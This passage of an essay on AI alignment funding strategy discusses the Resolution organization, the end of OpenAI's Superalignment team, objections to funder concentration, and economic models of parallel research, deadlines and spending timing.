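Access to unreleased models may matter as much as money. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on a behavioral audit, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. Only people with access to Anthropic's unreleased models could have run this experiment. Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company but stayed outside because they want to be free to say so loudly if they find only obstacles, and they think company safety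 teams have settled on too few approaches.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI had already made a similar bet in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use the computing power to scale up its work. In December, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, launched a $10 million program offering grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers.

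The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." People familiar with the team told *Fortune* that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the promised share.

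A company can break a pledge of computing power more easily than it can take back a grant, because it keeps the machines and its product teams want them too. The pledge also had no yearly schedule, so it was hard to say in the first year whether OpenAI was behind. The outside grants were safer because, once a university had its money, a change of priorities at OpenAI could end its chance of a renewal but not its current project. The researchers also kept working, and Leike soon joined Anthropic to continue similar research. The main loss was the plan itself, which had more than three years left.

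Coefficient has no product that competes for Resolution's computing, and Resolution can spend its grant on computing from any supplier. Resolution still depends on a single funder's judgment for the $52 million and, unless it finds other donors, for any later funding. OpenAI has since put $7.5 million into the Alignment Project, the AISI fund that Irving's former team ran. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that no single organization can ensure that AGI is safe and beneficial.

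### Objections and replies

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, argues in Funding Anthropalypse's *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) that new money should build rivals to Coefficient instead of enlarging it. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. If the dominant funder turns an organization down, often no one else can replace the money. Lewars also thinks that the same people would correct each other's mistakes better in separate organizations than in one office, and that a funder should not assess both $100 million grants and $100,000 ones.

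Lewars concedes that rival foundations might poach the few experienced grantmakers, hire people with the same opinions and make worse grants at first. They might also pay for the same project twice, and the unilateralist's curse would get worse. Lewars replies that there would be fewer than fifteen large funders and they could compare notes, though this would make them somewhat less independent. Lewars discloses running an advisory firm and a fund that would gain from this advice.

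Lewars also doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving each year. Coefficient's AI safety commitments are on track to nearly triple in 2026, which weakens this objection but doesn't show that the extra grants are as good as the earlier ones.

Large organizations can also take people away from smaller ones. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers who could start new groups, and it doesn't plan to train beginners. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported in August that Resolution was approaching 30 staff. Some of them came from the merger with Timaeus and already worked on alignment, so their move adds only the work they can do at Resolution that they couldn't do before. Resolution says it will publish openly by default and urge funders to support smaller groups, and its regranting budget should help a little. But Resolution's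 staff will tend to fund people they already think well of, so regranting is a weak protection against the organization's blind spots.

A more basic objection is that aligning superintelligence may be beyond current human institutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, suspects that it is, and Irving signaled strong disagreement when the two debated in August (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). If Yudkowsky is right, the most useful thing Resolution could produce is convincing evidence of the obstacles, which is one of its stated aims.

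Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, takes a less bleak view. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he doesn't think any current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find the solution. That supports Resolution's two main choices, to pursue several approaches and to invest in automation.

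### Early signs to watch for

The two conditions on the $52 million are about hiring and computing, so Resolution could meet them without learning anything new about alignment. A funder deciding whether to renew the grant, or to copy it, would do better to look for results that the arguments for a large organization predict:

| What to check | When | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking of AI-written research | Mid-2027 | Staff catch most errors that a colleague has planted | Output grows faster than staff can check it |
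| Hiring | Mid-2027 | New directors bring research areas and people from outside alignment | Most staff come from other alignment groups |
| Joint work | End of 2027 | Learning theory predicts something about debate, and an experiment confirms it | The founding groups publish much as they did before |
| Willingness to stop | End of 2027 | Resolution drops a line of research and publishes the reason | Every line continues whatever the results |
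| Use by AI companies | Mid-2028 | A company changes its training because of Resolution's work | Companies share no unreleased models |
| Other funders | Before the base runs out | Another funder reviews the work and pays a large share | Coefficient is still the only major funder |

The test with planted errors is the cheapest and could start almost at once. Someone who isn't checking the work would insert mistakes into AI-written proofs and experiments, and Resolution would count how many the checkers found. If they caught 15 out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%, which is too wide to be much use. At the same catch rate, about 72 planted errors would narrow the range to roughly 10 points either side of 75%. The errors would have to resemble the ones AI systems make, since obvious mistakes would make the checkers look better than they are.

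## How an uncertain deadline changes the choice

Resolution's founders think a near deadline calls for one large organization, but the organizers of Fast Grants responded to the pandemic with hundreds of small awards. Economists have studied part of this problem since the 1950s, when the US Air Force had to decide how many rival designs to fund to get a new aircraft quickly.

### Trying several designs at once

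The best-known analysis is a 1961 paper by Richard Nelson. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells Nelson's main example, in which an air force wants a new fighter and does not know which design is best. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which then takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing takes $100 million and 50 months.

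If the air force builds two prototypes at once, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. The average cost is

2 × 10 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million

The same method gives the other figures in this table:

| Plan | Average cost | Average time | Chance of finishing within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0M | 58.0 months | 40% |
| Two at once | $88.0M | 50.8 months | 64% |
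| Three at once | $90.8M | 46.5 months | 78% |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4M | 65.7 months | 40% |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one. Nelson calculated that three would be best if each month of delay cost the air force $1 million. Scherer added the last row. Testing designs one after another is the cheapest plan because the air force stops building prototypes once it finds a good one. It is also the slowest, and makes sense only if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000. For a funder with a four-year deadline, it is no better than building a single prototype.

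*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) gives three conditions that favor parallel work: the advance is large, nobody knows which route is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Alignment ideas that researchers can test on small models meet all three, but ideas that they can test only by training a large model don't meet the third.

### Start-up time

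Nelson's example is about how many approaches to pay for, and it leaves open how large each team should be. A simple model can add that. Suppose a team with a yearly grant g makes the discovery a funder wants at a rate of k × g^a per year. Here k is a constant, and a measures the returns to grant size, as the exponent b did in Fortin and Currie's curve. A funder with a yearly budget B can pay for B/g teams. If they work independently, their rates add up to

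h = (B/g) × k × g^a = k × B × g^(a−1)

The chance that at least one team succeeds within T years is 1 − e^(−hT).

For any deadline T, smaller grants give a higher h and so a better chance of success if a is below 1, while larger grants are better if a is above 1. The deadline alone therefore doesn't determine which grant size is better.

It starts to matter when the two kinds of funding take different amounts of time to get going. If s is the start-up time in years, the chance of success by T is zero until s and then

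1 − e^(−h(T−s))

Suppose dispersed grants have h = 0.2 and s = 0.25, so researchers start work after three months. A large program takes 18 months to hire and plan (s = 1.5) but then makes discoveries 50% faster (h = 0.3), perhaps because the work has a high minimum cost. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate for alignment. The two approaches are equally good when 0.2(T − 0.25) = 0.3(T − 1.5), which gives T = 4 years.

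| Deadline | Dispersed grants | Large program |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 4 years | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 5 years | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 8 years | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Even odds of 2 or 8 years | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The last row shows why a funder should not plan for the average date. If the deadline is equally likely to be two or eight years away, the dispersed grants are better, even though the program is better at the average of five years. The grants do much better if the deadline is in two years and only slightly worse if it is in eight, because by then they would probably have succeeded. In this example, dispersed grants are better whenever the chance of the two-year deadline is above about 31%.

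The result reverses if the program takes six months to set up instead of 18. The program then wins by 0.63 to 0.54 at even odds, and it stays ahead as long as it starts within about 14 months. The Lean FRO took longer than that to open, but Resolution started with teams that already existed. So when time may be short, expanding a working group can be a good use of a large grant even if founding a new one is not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly warns that many preparations by governments and AI companies may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines.

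The choice also depends on how hard alignment is. If it is ten times harder, so that both rates fall to a tenth, the program has the better chance of success at even odds, 9.6% to 8.9%. When success is unlikely, its probability rises almost in a straight line with time, so the average date becomes a good guide. A funder who thinks alignment is very hard therefore has more reason to build a program, even a slow one, than a funder who thinks a few good ideas would be enough.

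### How many approaches are really different

Adding up the teams' rates assumes that their chances of success are unrelated. In practice, many of them may be correlated bets. Suppose each approach to alignment has a 40% chance of being sound, meaning that it can work at all. If every team uses the same approach, the chance of success can never exceed 0.4, however many teams there are and however long they have. With five independent approaches, the chance that at least one is sound is

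1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 0.92

A deadline reduces the value of this variety. Suppose dispersed grants reach results at the same rate as before if the approach behind them is sound, and the funder either backs one approach or splits the money equally between five. With H = 0.2(T − 0.25), the chance of success is 0.4(1 − e^(−H)) for one approach and 1 − [1 − 0.4(1 − e^(−H/5))]^5 for five:

| Deadline | One approach | Five independent approaches |
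|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 8 years | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.92 |

Spreading money across approaches gains little within two years, because most teams will not have found anything by then even if their approach is sound. It gains more if teams on the same approach tend to repeat each other's work. But variety mostly protects against a mistake that only time would reveal, so a funder who is confident of a two-year deadline can reasonably concentrate on the approach it favors.

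Real variety also requires researchers to look in different places. Scherer compared research to throwing darts at a board with 100 cells, each holding a different payoff. A few cells were worth far more than the rest, as is typically true of inventions. With 100 random throws, about 36 landed on cells that an earlier dart had hit. When each throw cost $6,000, the average profit was highest at 50 random throws, compared with 22 for a player with perfect aim, so poor aim is a reason to throw more darts. Scherer adds that if one organization makes all the throws and favors certain broad approaches, more darts will land on the same cells and the average payoff will fall.

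Having many independent decision-makers does not guarantee variety either. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* notes that many of the possible approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge. People who read the same papers can easily pick the same approach. According to *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, some duplication is worthwhile when nobody knows what will work, but competing firms may do too much of it. Alignment's funders also share donors and evaluators, which makes duplication more likely. They can count the approaches they fund more easily than they can judge which is best.

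### Soon or later

Most published models of AI risk and timing are about when to spend money or effort, not how to divide it. They are still relevant to the choice, because a small grant can fund work almost immediately, while a new institution is mainly an investment in later work.

A near deadline can deserve attention even if it is unlikely, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared extra safety work aimed at AI arriving "soon" (within 20 years) with work aimed at AI arriving "later" (20 to 70 years away). The model assumes that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the total effort, so ten times as much total effort makes an extra hour worth a tenth as much. The value of soon work relative to later work is then the product of three ratios. Cotton-Barratt filled them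 in with the median guesses of a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

| Ratio | Median guess |
|---|---|
| Probability of AI soon ÷ probability of AI later | 0.22 |
| Usefulness of today's work if AI comes soon ÷ its usefulness if AI comes later | 1.5 |
| Total work on the problem if AI comes later ÷ total work if it comes soon | 10 |

The product is 3.3, which makes soon work about three times as valuable. But guesses for the last ratio alone ran from 1.4 to 30, which would put the product anywhere from about 0.5 to 10.

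Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work today attracts more work later, so a 1% boost to the field now leaves it 1% larger from then on. In that model, later work is about 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions, and the truth is probably somewhere between them. The probability of AI arriving soon has presumably risen since 2015, which favors doing the work sooner.

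Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gave the argument for waiting to do direct research. Researchers are nearsighted about the distant future and may solve the wrong problem, so early research aimed at a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Recruiting people or correcting the field's direction is worth more if done early, perhaps ten times as much. Ord therefore recommended more of that work for the following decade and more direct research afterward. That advice relied on a survey in which experts' median date for human-level AI was 2040. The decade is now over, and a commenter on the essay in January 2026 thought the field should have put even more into growth, because it still lacked enough talented people. An earlier commenter had replied that research itself attracts good researchers to a field.

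In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that the field should plan a portfolio for a wide range of possible dates for transformative AI. His own 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, according to *Monday AI Radar 18*. In an August interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work for short timelines has special advantages, such as being more concrete and more neglected. A portfolio suits the whole field better than it suits each funder. A funder with three staff may do better to pick one range of dates, provided that others cover the rest.

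### How much to spend each year

Some models estimate what share of their wealth funders should spend each year. Spending early gets more research done before a near deadline, while investing the money pays for more research later. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, funders should start spending about 3% a year once the median date for AGI is within a few decades. Before then, they should spend nothing if AGI is very unlikely in the current decade.

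Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, recommended much more. They imagined a single funder with $4 billion who spends on research and on influence over AI developers. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve: the first efforts achieve little, the next achieve a lot, and the last add little again. These are roughly the shares of the money that the funder should spend each year until 2030:

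| How hard safety is | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

If safety is hard and the date is distant, the funder is at the flat bottom of the curve and does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part. Cook and Corlouer's results probably differ from those of the 3% model partly because that model assigns value to leftover money, which donors can spend on other good causes after AGI, while Cook and Corlouer count only the chance that AGI goes well.

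The model also has diminishing returns to each year's total research spending, with an exponent of 0.3. Spending $10 million in one year therefore produces 10^0.3, or 2.0 units of research, while spending $5 million in each of two years produces 2 × 5^0.3, or 3.2. This is a reason to avoid a sudden rush of spending, but it applies to the whole field's annual budget and is not evidence about the size of individual grants.

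Users can set around 40 inputs in the model, and Cook says each estimate got at least five minutes' thought, "sometimes no more." The model leaves out research funded by others, which Cook and Corlouer think is probably its biggest weakness. Spending 5% to 35% of their $4 billion each year would be $200 million to $1.4 billion. The funders in Manifund's table expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, although their wealth has also grown since 2022.

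Jones (2025) estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that society could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the paper's scenarios. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion, about 160 times the total in Manifund's table. If the estimate is even close, the size of the total budget matters more than how funders divide it.

### Whether to save for the intelligence explosion

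Forethought, a research organization, has recently published two arguments that funders should hurry less. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which it calls a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. People who can do useful research now probably have the most effect in the 2027 world, where there are too few of them. Funders probably have the most effect in the 2035 world, because new projects cannot absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year. This limit resembles the start-up time in the worked model, but it applies to the whole field.

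In Forethought's July 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson go further and argue that large donors should spend most of their money during the period when AI is rapidly improving itself. They reason that investments might have grown 10 to 100 times by then, and that donors could buy AI labor without hiring anyone. They therefore reject the idea that money is useless once AGI arrives.

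MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) recommends 30% to 50%, and argues that future donors already hold AI stocks, so a donor who waits may end up with ten times as much money but a smaller share of all giving. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that new donors may not be ready to give before the critical period, and that organizations need years to earn the trust of policymakers and AI companies.

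Carol N's case seems stronger for alignment research. AI labor is most useful to a funder who can tell good research from bad, and people have to learn that beforehand. Saved money would also be worth nothing if a misaligned system ends the period. But MacAskill and Davidson are right that the deadline may not be a sharp cutoff. In the worked example, if a result that arrives up to two years late is still worth half as much, then at even odds of a deadline in two or eight years, the dispersed grants' lead shrinks from 0.54 versus 0.50 to 0.62 versus 0.61.

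Models of what AI companies should do also favor early effort. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, making AI more capable, and safety research. Safety knowledge builds up and reduces the danger from every later model. In one scenario, an 18-month race to systems that beat top human experts, the company must halve the danger nearly six times to keep it under a fixed monthly limit. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all its computing power on safety. The company can delay development by at most 12 months, which gives it 30 months in total. Doing safety research first and then catching up leads to an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only about two-thirds as productive as the scenario assumes.

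A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), also finds that it is better to do more of the extra safety work early, because knowledge gained early protects more of what follows. Gan took the dangers from forecasters' judgments rather than estimating them from data. The conclusion also depends on whether knowledge about today's models carries over to later ones. Cook and Corlouer guess that if AGI does not arrive until 2050, only 1% to 30% of research on current language models will still be useful.

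### Steps that must come in order

Extra teams help most when they can search at the same time, but some research has to proceed in sequence because each step depends on the one before. Ord calls this serial depth and compares it to building a skyscraper one story at a time. Serial depth is a reason to start early, though Ord was unsure how early, since examples from business suggest a couple of years at most.

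Serial work is the best case for a single organization under a near deadline. Suppose a result needs five steps of three months each. Separate groups that learn of each other's results through papers lose six months at each of the four handovers, so they need

5 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 39 months

Colleagues in one office who lose only a week each time need about 16 months. But a new organization that takes 18 months to set up would need about 34 in total, only five fewer than the separate groups. If the separate groups shared unfinished results within a month, they would need 19 months, about 15 fewer than the new organization. A funder could get that kind of sharing by requiring it in grants and funding a common forum, without founding a new organization.

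AI could shorten the steps themselves. Agents can already run small training experiments in half an hour, so a chain of ten may take a day. Training a large model or watching how people use a deployed system still takes weeks or months, and adding agents does not shorten that time. MacAskill worries that the case for saving money could fail if learning how to spend it well depends on real-world experience that cannot be rushed.

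### Moving money as evidence arrives

A funder can choose in stages. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) describes continuing several approaches until the choice between them is clear. Operation Warp Speed and the Manhattan Project worked this way.

The value of moving money depends on how soon the evidence comes. Take five approaches again, each with a 40% chance of being sound, and a deadline two years away. If the funder splits its money equally and never moves it, 40% goes to sound approaches on average, which amounts to 0.8 years of its budget. Now suppose a test after six months shows which approaches are sound, and the funder moves everything to those. There is a 92% chance that at least one is, so the useful spending is

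0.4 × 0.5 + 0.92 × 1.5 ≈ 1.6 years of its budget

If the test takes 18 months, the figure falls to about 1.1. Real tests would be less reliable, and teams can't always change approach in a month. Reviewers agreed so little in *TASTE* that a funder would also need to rely on experimental results rather than another round of reviews.

Grants also have to be short enough to leave time for a second round. Scherer calculated that for projects with a 1% chance of success each, spreading them over two rounds was much more profitable than starting them all at once, while a third or fourth round added little. Six-month grants leave time for a second round before a two-year deadline, but two-year grants don't. Without a deadline, it is cheaper to start small and expand. In one of Scherer's examples, the cheapest way to a 95% chance of success was to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects in six successive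 rounds. That schedule is risky with an uncertain deadline, because nearly half of the 60 projects come in the last two rounds, which may never happen.

A funder can also start with dispersed grants while preparing a program. In the worked example, suppose it makes small grants for the first 18 months while a few people plan the program, then moves the whole budget to the program when it is ready. If the deadline is equally likely to be two or eight years away, the chance of success is 0.61, compared with 0.54 for dispersed grants alone and 0.50 for the program alone. This works only if preparation is cheap and the grants end on time. Coefficient Giving's pre-seed awards could pay for this preparation.

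Funders could hold some money back until the deadline is clearer. Cook and Corlouer modeled a "fire alarm" that tells funders exactly when AGI will arrive. With a year's warning and 20% of their money left, funders did 56% better on the model's measure of success than with no warning. With six months' warning and 10% left, they did 36% better. A real warning would be much less precise, since forecasters still disagree by decades. Six months would also be too short to set up most new organizations, so the reserve would mainly help a funder that already had good teams ready to expand.
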